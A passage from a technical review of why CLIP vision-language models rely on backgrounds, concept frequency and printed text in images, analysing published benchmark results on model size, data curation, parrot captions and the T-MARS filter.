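Xue and colleagues' experiments agree with their theory, but only some of them bear on backgrounds. In one, a model had to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. In training, 99.5% of the low digits had a blue background and 99.5% of the high ones had a red one. CLIP training was more robust than supervised training when simulated captions named the exact digit, but less specific captions removed much of that gain. In another experiment, they trained only a small network on top of frozen pretrained encoders, using MSCOCO and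 Conceptual Captions, two collections of captioned photographs. Replacing the captions with bare labels reduced robustness, but they measured this on altered versions of ImageNet, which mostly involve changes other than conflicting backgrounds.

Scores on Waterbirds give a rough idea of which assumption fits real models. We can calculate an object effect $a$ and a background effect $b$ for each model from the four group accuracies that Ranasinghe and colleagues published. In the linear model, the ratio $b/a$ equals $\mu^2(2p-1)/(1+\pi\sigma^2)$, and the background outweighs the object when this ratio is above 1. The ratio is about 0.3 for OpenAI's CLIP, which fits the assumption of Xue and colleagues, and about 1.6 for the CLIP trained on 12 million pairs. The two models differ mainly in $a$. Two models on one benchmark are weak evidence, and CLIP may respond differently to pasted birds than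 to web photographs. Still, a background effect of ordinary size seems able to outweigh the object effect when CLIP knows the object poorly.

### A shortcut learned in fine-tuning

To test their theory, Wang and colleagues built ColoredCOCO, which has objects of nine classes on plain coloured backgrounds. In the training set, 80% of the images in each class have that class's own background colour, such as cyan for birds, and the other 20% are spread over ten other colours. In the out-of-distribution test images, each object is on the background colour of one of the other eight classes.

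They fine-tuned OpenAI's models on these images with the CLIP loss, using captions that named either the object alone or the object and its background colour. For comparison, they fine-tuned the image encoders with ordinary class labels.

| Model | Training | Usual colours | Another class's colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None (zero-shot) | 69.67% | 68.33% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP loss, object captions | 95.67% | 0.78% |
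| ResNet-50 | CLIP loss, object and colour captions | 94.11% | 0.22% |
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | 94.44% | 5.33% |
| ViT-B/16 | None (zero-shot) | 73.11% | 71.22% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP loss, object captions | 97.89% | 21.00% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP loss, object and colour captions | 97.11% | 1.67% |
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 94.78% | 1.33% |

Before fine-tuning, changing the colours lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 900 images each, and at that size a two-point difference is within sampling error. After fine-tuning, the ResNet-50 got 0.78% right, which would be seven images out of 900. Guessing among nine classes would get about 100 right, so the model must have been predicting the class that the colour belonged to.

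The fine-tuned models could still recognise the objects. If the test images with usual colours have the same mix as the training images, the colour alone gives the answer for 80% of them. The ResNet-50 scored 95.67%, so it must also have recognised at least 78% of the objects whose colour did not indicate the class. It could identify a bird on a neutral colour but followed the colour when that pointed to another class. In the linear model, this happens when $\mu^2(2p-1)$ is larger than the weight of the object.

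OpenAI's corpus presumably has no captions that tie birds to plain cyan backgrounds, so the model could not have learned this shortcut in pretraining. It learned the shortcut from the biased split, as networks trained on Waterbirds do. ColoredCOCO therefore gives no evidence about the shortcuts CLIP learned from the web, beyond showing that a cue absent from the web data does little harm to a zero-shot model.

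The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that the CLIP loss offers little protection against shortcuts when the training data have a strong correlation. The one exception was the ViT-B/16 with object captions, which kept 21% accuracy against 1.33% for the supervised version, though this was still 50 points below the zero-shot model. The test was harsh, because Wang and colleagues chose each fine-tuned model by its accuracy on images with the usual colours, which favours settings that rely on colour. They also tried learning rates up to 0.001, which is high for fine-tuning CLIP and may have overwritten much of the pretraining.

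Adding the colour to the captions didn't help either model, as both papers' mathematics would predict. But neither version of the captions included any detail about the individual bird or aeroplane. Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes fully detailed captions ($\pi=1$), but their experiment has $\pi=0$, where Xue and colleagues also expect no gain over supervised training.

A follow-up experiment has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues suspected that CLIP's text encoder might not understand the captions, so they replaced it with perfect codes for the digit and the colour of coloured handwritten digits. CLIP training and supervised training then gave similar results. In a typical setting with ten classes, the two methods correctly classified 48% and 52% of the images with reversed colours, with standard deviations of more than five points. But a code for "7, red" contains no more information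 about the digit than its label does, so it lacks the detail that is supposed to give CLIP its advantage. Alt-text on the web probably falls between such codes and a full description, and how much it describes the object matters for both theories.

### How often a concept appears

Both linear models assume two equally common classes and plenty of training data, but web corpora contain many photographs of dogs and very few of some snakes. If the background does the most harm when CLIP has learned little about the object, that harm should also depend on how many photographs of the object the corpus contains.

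The largest study of this is by Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, including ImageNet's class names and the bird species of CUB, and measured each one's concept frequency in the training data. For CLIP, the corpora ranged from 3 million pairs to LAION-400M. The count has three parts:

1. Software reduces every caption to the base forms of its words and indexes them. A caption counts for "polar bear" if it contains both "polar" and "bear".
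2. An image-tagging model, RAM++, checks every image for each of the concepts.
3. The matched frequency is the number of pairs in which both the caption and the image contain the concept.

They then compared these frequencies with the zero-shot accuracy of ten CLIP models, averaged over 17 classification datasets. Accuracy rose in a straight line as frequency rose exponentially:

$$\text{accuracy}(c)\approx u+v\,\log_{10} f(c)$$

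If $v$ were ten points, increasing the number of photographs of an animal from 1,000 to 10,000 would raise accuracy by ten points, and increasing it to 100,000 would raise accuracy by another ten. The published trend lines average over many concepts of similar frequency, so accuracy for a single animal can be far from the line.

Frequent concepts also tend to have more training images that resemble the test images, which could produce the trend by itself. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues took a corpus of 200 million images, removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets, and retrained on the rest. Accuracy fell considerably, but the trend remained. It also held in a corpus made entirely of synthetic images and captions.

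Concept frequencies were strongly correlated across corpora, even though the corpora were collected and filtered differently. Models trained on the two closed corpora, OpenAI's and WebLI, also did much worse on Let It Wag!, a test set that Udandarao and colleagues assembled from concepts that are rare in the open corpora. So an open corpus seems to be a reasonable guide to what is rare in a closed one. This result concerns single concepts, but if the frequencies of concept pairs are also correlated across corpora, that would help explain why OpenAI's CLIP does worse on CounterAnimal's hard photographs, which were chosen using a LAION-trained model. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) also studies rare concepts.

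### How often it appears with a background

The frequency of polar bears in the corpus and the share of them on snow are different quantities, and they predict different things. For a background $b$ and two competing names $c$ and $c'$, the evidence that the background gives for $c$ is

$$E(b)=\log\frac{P(b\mid c)}{P(b\mid c')}$$

If 95% of polar bears and 5% of brown bears are on snow, then $E(\text{snow})=\log 19\approx 2.9$. If 95% of brown bears were on snow too, $E$ would be zero, and snow would be useless for telling the bears apart even though nearly every polar bear is on it. The frequency $f$ rises tenfold while $E$ stays the same if the corpus grows to ten times as many photographs of both bears from the same kinds of website.

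Frequency should therefore predict errors on every background, because a model trained on few echidnas recognises them poorly anywhere. $E$ should predict the gap between backgrounds, which is the shortcut. CounterAnimal seems to contain both kinds of failure. The model used to select its photographs does well on polar bears in snow but 27 points worse on grass. Its accuracy on echidnas drops by only 16 points, from 20.0% on their better background to 4.1% on their worse one, but it is low on both. Rarity could explain the low accuracy, and so could ImageNet's label for the animal, which also lists "spiny anteater" and "anteater".

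Frequency and background may also interact. If 5% of an animal's photographs show it on an unusual background, a corpus with 1,000 photographs of the animal has 50 exceptions and one with 100,000 has 5,000. The larger number makes no difference in the linear model, because only the proportion enters the covariance, but a deep network might learn more from 5,000 exceptions than from 50.

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on images with combinations of objects that never occur together in its pretraining corpus. They could accurately predict its performance from each object's individual frequency in that corpus. They conclude that CLIP learns objects separately and can recombine them. However, the 14-point gap that Qu and Xie found between common and rare caption pairs seems to suggest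 that combinations do matter.

The two results are compatible. Wiedemer and colleagues compare unseen combinations with one another, so only the individual frequencies can make a difference. This doesn't show that CLIP does as well on an unseen combination as on a familiar one. Their images also come from retrieval tasks, in which a model has to match images with captions. The caption "a polar bear on grass" matches the grass as well as the bear. In zero-shot classification, the prompt names only the bear, so the grass contributes nothing or supports a different animal. CLIP could therefore represent both the bear and the grass correctly and still name the wrong animal.

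Wiedemer and colleagues suggest balancing how often objects occur in the training data. This should reduce errors on rare animals, but it wouldn't necessarily weaken shortcuts. A curator who adds photographs of a rare animal from the usual sources also adds more of its usual background, and $E$ doesn't change. Weakening the shortcut would require balancing the backgrounds for each animal, or at least keeping the unusual photographs that a filter might discard.

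Measuring $E$ requires counting the images that show snow and have captions naming a polar bear, and comparing that with the same count for brown bears, because the shortcut in the linear model comes from the background in the image and the animal in the caption. The published studies used different counts. The matched frequency of Udandarao and colleagues requires the same concept in both the image and the caption. Qu and Xie required the words for both the animal and the background in the caption, where "snow" will often be missing. Wang and colleagues came closer because they looked at the images in their search of LAION-5B, but they covered only 100 search results per animal.

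Udandarao and colleagues have already built and released most of what such a count needs. Their caption index can find the animals, and RAM++ has tagged the images for a list of concepts that includes scene names such as "sky". A researcher could combine the two to count how often animals and backgrounds appear together, or do the same for social cues such as gender. The tags would need checking by hand on a sample, because a tagging model that learned from similar photographs may itself be more likely to tag a polar bear when there is snow around it, or snow when there is a polar bear.

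## Do larger models or larger datasets remove the shortcuts?

Larger models and larger datasets have not removed CLIP's shortcuts so far, and researchers disagree about whether they weaken the shortcuts. In the linear model of CLIP's training, adding more web data of the same kind does not change the strength of the link between polar bears and snow. The linear model does not cover the effect of network size.

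Three studies have measured the effect of model size. On CounterAnimal, whose animal photographs were sorted by one CLIP model's errors, larger models lose less accuracy on the hard backgrounds. On UrbanCars, where a car appears with a misleading background and a misleading object, model size is almost unrelated to worst-group accuracy. On COVAR, which puts the same objects in new settings, the largest models still make many errors caused by the background.

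### Larger models on CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues tested the same photographs on CLIP models of several sizes. ViT-H, ViT-G and ViT-bigG are larger versions of the ViT-L transformer.

| Image encoder | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
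| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's corpus | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's corpus | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.04 | 0.20 |
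| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 | 1.09 | 0.23 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Wang and colleagues don't report $a$ and $b$, so both are estimated from the two accuracies as for Waterbirds, with the easy accuracy giving $a+b$ and the hard accuracy giving $a-b$. Here $b$ covers every difference between the easy and hard photographs, not only the background. The estimate of $b$ is also rough because the accuracies are averages over 45 animals.

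Among the models trained on LAION-2B, the drop falls from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14, with a small reversal at ViT-G/14. The trend also appears with OpenAI's 80 prompt templates, where the drop is 15.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 10.0 for ViT-G/14. (The 80-template figures for ViT-bigG/14 are identical to its single-prompt figures, so they are probably a copying error.)

About two thirds of that improvement is a ceiling effect, since the same shift in margin lowers accuracy by fewer percentage points when accuracy is near 100%. If ViT-bigG/14 had the same $b$ as ViT-B/16, its higher $a$ would reduce the drop to 13.7 points. The remaining 3.1 points of the improvement come from its smaller $b$. The larger model's $a$ is nearly three times as high, but its $b$ is only about a quarter lower.

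Drops in percentage points also shrink when accuracy is near zero. A ViT-B/32 trained on a 14-million-pair subset of DataComp drops 14.3 points, compared with 16.0 for the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, but the ViT-B/32 recognises only 25.9% of the easy animals and 11.7% of the hard ones. A model trained on 1.4 million pairs drops only 0.01 points because it gets almost nothing right.

Researchers correct for this with effective robustness, which is how much a model's accuracy on a hard test exceeds what its accuracy on an ordinary test predicts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared many ImageNet classifiers on this measure and found that the clearest cases of effective robustness were models trained on much more data, but that more data didn't help every model. Wang and colleagues also applied the measure to CounterAnimal and found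 that larger models and better data still helped more than additional data.

The choice of ordinary test matters when models have different training data. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, controlled for accuracy on several ordinary tests that together covered the training data of all the models. CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models had looked large when ImageNet was the only ordinary test, but it shrank under this control. CounterAnimal has one ordinary test, the easy group, and its backgrounds were chosen using a model trained on LAION-400M. Small differences in effective robustness between models trained on different corpora are therefore uncertain.

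### More data on CounterAnimal

LAION-2B has more than five times as many pairs as LAION-400M and a similar filter, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of data size. The larger corpus lowers the drop by only 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14. With 80 templates, the gains are about two points for each model.

Even these gains may be overstated. The model used to select CounterAnimal's photographs was trained on LAION-400M, so the photographs are probably especially hard for other models trained on that dataset.

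Wang and colleagues exclude LAION-400M from their comparison for this reason. They compare OpenAI's corpus, DataComp-1B and LAION-2B, from smallest to largest, and the ViT-B/16 drops are 16.5, 16.1 and 20.0 points. The comparison can't show whether more data makes the shortcut worse, because the three corpora were also filtered differently.

### The study of 194 models

Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public models from 16 families, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They measured each model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and its zero-shot worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars.

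Their prompts avoid some of the problems with earlier ones. The UrbanCars prompts name types of car (compact, sports and sedan for urban cars, and truck, jeep and pickup for country cars) instead of using the words "urban" and "country", which could lead the model to use the background. The CelebA prompts for people who aren't blond include grey-haired and bald people.

The study uses Spearman's correlation, $\rho$, to measure how well a ranking of the models by a design choice, such as the number of parameters, agrees with their ranking by a score. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

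| Design choice | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Image patches per picture | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Sarridis and colleagues conclude that model size stops helping as a benchmark's misleading cues become more complex, while data size keeps helping. High ImageNet accuracy is also a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, where three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0% score 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

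The correlation with data size depends partly on very weak models. Models trained on 13 million pairs from CommonPool, the collection that DataComp filters, average 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 21.2% on the worst group of UrbanCars. The worst-group average on UrbanCars is 62.0% with 1 billion pairs and 60.8% with 12.8 billion. So the benefit seems to come from having enough data to recognise the vehicles, and it levels off after that.

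A matched comparison suggests the same. A ViT-B/16 gets 66.4% on UrbanCars when trained on LAION-400M and 67.2% when trained on LAION-2B, a change about as small as the one on CounterAnimal. But the ViT-B/32, which uses larger image patches, improves from 52.0% to 66.0%.

### What happens when only model size grows

Large models are usually trained on large datasets, so a correlation across all 194 models can't isolate the effect of model size. Sarridis and colleagues therefore found 11 sets of models that differ only in transformer size and compared every pair within each set, 26 pairs in all.

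| Benchmark | Average change with the larger model | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | +2.63 points | 25 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst group | −0.56 points | 10 | 16 |
| UrbanCars, worst group | −4.22 points | 12 | 13 |

The ImageNet result is solid, but the average change of −4.22 points on UrbanCars is weak evidence that larger models rely more on shortcuts. The 26 changes range from −48.0 to +35.2 points, with a standard deviation of 24. The average would have a standard error of almost five points even if the changes were independent, and they aren't, because the same model appears in up to three pairs.

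SigLIP and SigLIP 2 account for the whole decline. Their nine comparisons average −14.9 points, while the other 17 average +1.5. In all five SigLIP sets, the ViT-L model does worse than the ViT-B, by 10 to 48 points. The result is consistent but comes from two related families trained on one corpus.

The scores also do not change steadily with size. The LAION-2B models score 72.8% (ViT-L/14), 48.8% (ViT-H/14), 70.0% (ViT-G/14) and 78.4% (ViT-bigG/14), so whether the larger model does better depends on which two you compare.

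Sampling error explains little of the differences between UrbanCars scores. Almost all the published scores are multiples of 0.4%, so each group probably has 250 test images, and the standard error of a single score is at most about three points. Differences of 20 or 40 points must come from the models or the prompts.

### How an offset can move the UrbanCars score

A preference for one answer, the offset in the model of Waterbirds errors, could produce such jumps. With two misleading cues, the mean margin of the worst group is

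$$m_{\text{worst}} = a - b_{\text{background}} - b_{\text{object}} - |c|$$

Here $a$ is how well the model recognises the car, the two $b$ terms are the effects of the cues, and $c$ is the model's offset towards "urban" or "country". Suppose $a=2.2$ and each cue has an effect of 0.4. With no offset, the worst group's margin is 1.4 and its accuracy is 92%. With an offset of 1.5, the margin is −0.1 and the accuracy is 46%, even though the model recognises cars just as well and relies on the cues no more.

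The published worst-group scores don't show how often this happens, because they give one number per model instead of one for each of the eight groups. The study's subgroup analysis gives a hint, though. Among images whose background and object both conflict with the label, accuracy correlates with model size at 0.16 and with data size at 0.54. For worst-group accuracy, the correlations are only 0.05 and 0.41. The subgroup contains both urban and country cars, so an offset that lowers accuracy on one kind raises it on the other, and the effects partly cancel out.

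On images where both cues agree with the label, the correlation between model size and accuracy is 0.52. Sarridis and colleagues interpret the contrast with 0.16 as larger models becoming better at exploiting context. If that were the main effect, larger models should do worse on the conflicting images, but the correlation there is still slightly positive. Larger models could instead be better at recognising cars, with a changing offset hiding the gain in the harder groups.

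Changing the prompts also changes the result. When Sarridis and colleagues used 80 templates, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19. That is weak, but in their table they mark a correlation of 0.19 between image size and UrbanCars as significant at the 1% level. The correlation with data size was more stable, at 0.49.

Parameter counts are also a crude measure of model size, because they combine the image and text encoders. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) varied the text encoder while keeping the image encoder the same. Over three training runs each, the average zero-shot score was 37.6% with a giant text encoder and 38.4% with a tiny one. The difference is small, and the average doesn't include UrbanCars, but the result means that two models with the same total size need not be equally good at classifying images.

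The cause of a low score is much clearer for a classifier trained on UrbanCars itself. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on the biased split loses 8.3 points when only the background conflicts, 10.1 when only the object does, and 61.4 when both do. Its worst group scores 20.0%. Group DRO, which trains on the same images but concentrates on the worst group, reaches 80.5%, so the biased training images explain the low score. A zero-shot model never saw those images, so a similar score could come from a shortcut learned from the web, an offset, or trouble with the word "jeep".

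### CelebA is close to its ceiling

On CelebA, model size correlates with worst-group accuracy at 0.48 across all 194 models, but in the matched comparisons worst-group accuracy falls slightly with size. This is probably because the matched models are already good, with worst-group accuracies between 78.9% and 87.6%, while the full collection includes many weak models with a lot of room to improve.

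The worst group may also change from one model to the next. Sarridis and colleagues say that it is typically blond men, and the official test split has 180 of them, so accuracy on that group must be a whole number of photographs out of 180. Of the 29 CelebA scores in the matched comparisons, 16 don't match any such fraction. For example, the LAION-2B ViT-bigG/14 scores 87.6%, but 157 correct photographs would give 87.2% and 158 would give 87.8%. If the study used the official split, those 16 scores come from another group.

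The average change of half a point therefore comes from comparing different groups of people as well as different models. It isn't evidence that larger models rely more on gender, and it doesn't show that they have stopped relying on it.

### Small objects on COVAR

*Concept Regions Matter* tested 18 CLIP models on COVAR. It reports background-driven errors as a share of all errors, and that share can stay high while the number of errors falls. The last column in the table converts it into a share of all images.

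| Model | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Accuracy, small objects | Background-driven, share of errors (small objects) | Background-driven, share of images (small objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7% | 30.1% | 35.5% | 24.8% |
| ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 60.2% | 31.0% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 33.5% | 32.7% | 21.7% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI's corpus | 56.5% | 28.3% | 30.1% | 21.6% |
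| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 32.6% | 30.2% | 20.4% |
| ViT-L/14, DFN-2B | 59.1% | 31.1% | 29.6% | 20.4% |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 63.2% | 38.2% | 29.4% | 18.2% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 27.2% | 30.5% | 22.2% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 24.2% | 50.7% | 38.4% |

For models trained on LAION-2B, moving from ViT-L/14 to the much larger ViT-bigG/14 reduces background-driven errors on small objects from 24.8% to 21.7% of images, a reduction of one eighth. For objects of normal size, the rate is 6.8% for both models.

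COVAR therefore agrees with CounterAnimal that larger models do somewhat better, and with Sarridis and colleagues that size doesn't solve the problem. The studies disagree partly because they use different measures. A drop is the difference between two groups, worst-group accuracy is the level of one group, and the COVAR figure is a share of the errors. A model that gets better at recognising everything will have a smaller drop, but its COVAR figure may not change.

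The tasks differ too. On CounterAnimal and COVAR, a model has to choose from 1,000 names, so a larger network's finer knowledge of species helps on every background. UrbanCars has only two kinds of car, and recognising a pickup is fairly easy, so the cues and the offset determine much of the score. The cues also have little in common, so the link between flamingos and water doesn't show how strongly web captions link sedans with traffic lights.

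All three studies find that smaller patches help. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 have nearly the same number of parameters, but ViT-B/16 splits an image of the same size into four times as many patches. On CounterAnimal, the LAION-2B version of ViT-B/16 drops 20.0 points and that of ViT-B/32 drops 24.2. On UrbanCars, larger patches lower worst-group accuracy in six of seven matched comparisons, and by 6.8 points on average. On COVAR's small objects, the ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp-1B has the highest share of background-driven errors of all 18 models.

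### Does curated data help?

Sarridis and colleagues report that curation improves UrbanCars scores by up to 25 points, based on averages of 78.7% for DFNDR-2B models and 54.1% for CommonCrawl-2.5B models. They attribute the difference to "curation alone", but the two averages cover different networks. The CommonCrawl-2.5B scores range from 26.8% for a ViT-H/14 to 70.8% for a ViT-B/16, so the average depends heavily on which networks are included. Most of the DFNDR-2B models seem to be from the MobileCLIP2 family, and their training data also include "reinforcement", which adds synthetic captions and the outputs of other models.

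The "unfiltered" label is also doubtful. The ViT-L/14 trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B gets 77.9% on ImageNet, while the same architecture trained on LAION-2B gets 75.2%, which would be surprising if the CommonCrawl data were raw. The CommonCrawl models are probably Meta's MetaCLIP, whose 2.5 billion image-text pairs come from Common Crawl but were balanced by topic.

Other corpora in the study show no such gain. The strictly filtered DFN-2B averages 62.8% on UrbanCars, compared with 62.2% for the more loosely filtered LAION-2B, 62.0% for DataComp-1B and 49.7% for the curated MetaCLIP2-2.5B. These averages are also unmatched, so they don't rule out a benefit from curation, but they don't support a general gain of 25 points.

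The COVAR evidence is similarly mixed. *Concept Regions Matter* says that curated data such as DataComp-1B reduces reliance on the background, and it names the DFN-5B ViT-H/14 as a large model that still has a substantial share of background-driven errors. But DFN-5B is also curated, and its model's share (29.4%) is slightly below those of the ViT-L/14 models from DataComp (30.2%) and OpenAI (30.1%). The LAION-2B ViT-L/14 has a clearly higher share, 35.5%.

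The only comparison common to all three studies is between two ViT-H/14 models with the same image resolution, one trained on LAION-2B and the other on DFN-5B.

| Measure | LAION-2B | DFN-5B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.9% | 83.4% |
| CounterAnimal, hard group | 73.1% | 79.1% |
| CounterAnimal, drop | 12.6 | 9.4 |
| COVAR, accuracy on new backgrounds | 60.2% | 63.2% |
| COVAR, background-driven errors on small objects, share of images | 23.3% | 18.2% |
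| CelebA, worst group | 84.4% | 87.0% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 48.8% | 84.8% |

The DFN-5B model is better on every line. Its 36-point lead on UrbanCars is probably inflated, because the LAION-2B ViT-H/14 does much worse there than the smaller and larger LAION-2B models. The lead over the LAION-2B ViT-bigG/14, which scores 78.4%, is 6.4 points. The DFN-5B dataset is also more than twice as large as LAION-2B, and the network that filtered it was trained partly on ImageNet. CounterAnimal and COVAR use ImageNet's class names, so the filter may have kept more pictures of the things they test. This shouldn't help much with hair colour.

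The studies therefore agree that a well-filtered corpus usually gives a better model than LAION-2B, including on images with misleading cues. They offer much less evidence that filtering weakens the effect of those cues. On CounterAnimal, replacing LAION-2B with DFN-2B raises $a$ for ViT-B/16 from 0.35 to 0.79 but lowers $b$ only from 0.27 to 0.25. DataComp-1B lowers $b$ more for ViT-L/14, from 0.25 to 0.20. OpenAI's corpus, which was selected by an older and simpler method based on search queries, gives ViT-B/16 a lower $b$ than either DFN-2B or DataComp-1B.

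This is roughly what one would expect, because neither DataComp's filter nor the DFN network selects for images of polar bears on grass. Better captions can help CLIP recognize polar bears more accurately on any background, but snow still predicts polar bears as well as it did before.

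## Does CLIP read text in the image instead of looking at the object?

CLIP often reads the text. When a handwritten word contradicts the object next to it, many CLIP models name the word instead of the object, and most of OpenAI's own models do so more than half the time. Filtering a corpus by CLIP similarity favours images whose captions repeat the words printed in them, and training on those images encourages a model to read text.

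### Why repeated words reward reading

If one caption in a thousand mentions a polar bear, about 33 of the 32,768 captions in a training batch do. A model that recognises only the bear has to guess among them, so its loss is $\log 33$, about 3.5. If a book cover's caption is the book's title, a model that reads the title can pick out the right caption, and its loss on that pair is close to zero whatever else the cover shows.

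Matching printed words to caption words also helps a model across the whole corpus, including on posters, packaging, slides and adverts, whereas the link between snow and polar bears helps only with polar bears.

Waterbirds and CelebA can't show whether CLIP relies on text in the image. Their groups differ in background or gender, and no group consists of birds or faces beside a misleading word. If a few photographs carry a signature or watermark, it is presumably unrelated to the label. A model that classified images by any printed words it found would therefore score about the same on these benchmarks as one that ignored printed words.

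### The apple with a paper label

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP at OpenAI, with first noticing that the model was learning to read. He then proposed attacking it with text. A "typographic attack" adds misleading words to a picture so that the model misclassifies it.

In the best-known example, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note on it as an iPod. In another, from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the word "iPod" appears eight times over a photograph of a meerkat. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. CLIP also classified a poodle as a piggy bank when the picture had dollar signs on it, because the dollar signs activated an internal unit that responds to finance, according to The Decoder. The example suggests that CLIP uses some of the same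 internal features for a thing and its written symbols.

These are striking cases that the researchers picked, so they don't show how often the attack works. They also all come from one network, the ResNet RN50x4.

### How much of LAION repeats its own text

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on almost two billion LAION-2B images and compared the words it found with the captions. They call a caption a "parrot caption" if it shares at least one word with the text in its image.

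- 54.6% of the images contain text.
- 61% of the images with text have a parrot caption, which makes a third of all the images. (The paper's introduction puts the share at over 90%, but its own counts give 61%.)
- 15.4% of all caption words also appear in the image. The figure is 30.5% if near matches count, which allows for spelling mistakes by the software.

LAION's filter probably raised these shares. Lin and colleagues erased the words that an image shared with its caption, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and remeasured the similarity to the caption with OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The average fell to 0.299, compared with 0.334 when they erased similar areas at random places. With $\alpha=100$, a difference of 0.035 multiplies the odds of a match by about 30. A pair that would have scored 0.26 on its picture alone could therefore pass LAION-2B's threshold of 0.28 because of the text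 in the image.

Conceptual 12M, which its makers filtered with rules instead of CLIP, supports this explanation. Only 37% of its images contain text, and 6.2% of its caption words appear in the image. The two collections also differ in other ways, so the filter may not explain the whole gap.

### Training with and without repeated words

Lin and colleagues then trained small CLIP models on different selections from LAION-2B and tested them on ImageNet.

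| Training pairs | Selection | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | Random | 36.0% | 31.4% |
| 12 million | No text in any image | 40.9% | 37.0% |
| 12 million | Text in every image | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| 3 million | Random | 20.4% | 13.1% |
| 3 million | Text in every image, but no word shared with the caption | 19.3% | 13.2% |
| 3 million | At least 30% of caption words in the image | 3.1% | 2.9% |
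| 3 million | All caption words in the image | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Models trained on images containing text did about as well as models trained on a random sample, as long as the captions didn't repeat that text. Models trained on parrot captions, which do repeat it, became good at matching pictures of words to the words but learned little about objects.

The type of image may explain part of the result. Images that contain their whole caption are often book covers, posters or slides, which would be poor training for recognising goldfish even if CLIP couldn't read. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the missing objects from the effect of the text.

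Lin and colleagues also trained a full model on 107 million LAION pairs without detected text. To test how well it reads, they rendered single words on blank backgrounds and measured the similarity between each picture and its word. The average was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for the model trained on LAION-2B. The text-free model reached 52.6% on ImageNet, below the 63.3% and 66.6% of the other two, but it trained on a quarter as much data as OpenAI's CLIP and about a twentieth as much as the LAION-2B model. The comparison therefore doesn't show how removing text affects accuracy at equal dataset size, though removing it helped at 12 million pairs.

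### T-MARS

Removing every image with text also discards useful pictures, such as a bottle of wine with the word "vintage" on its label. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand to see how common such images are. They then designed a filter, Text-Masking and Re-Scoring, that should keep them:

1. A text detector finds the areas of the image that contain text. It doesn't need to read the words, which makes it about ten times cheaper than text recognition.
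2. The program paints each area in the average colour of the pixels around it.
3. A pretrained CLIP model scores the masked image against the caption. The program discards the half of the pairs with the lowest scores and trains on the original, unmasked images of the rest.

| What matches the caption | Share of the 500 pairs | Discarded by T-MARS |
|---|---|---|
| The picture; the image has no text | 46.7% | 76 of 234 |
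| The picture and the text | 19.1% | 50 of 96 |
| Only the text | 20.7% | 95 of 103 |
| The picture, with unrelated text | 9.8% | 29 of 67, together with the next row |
| Nothing | 3.7% | |

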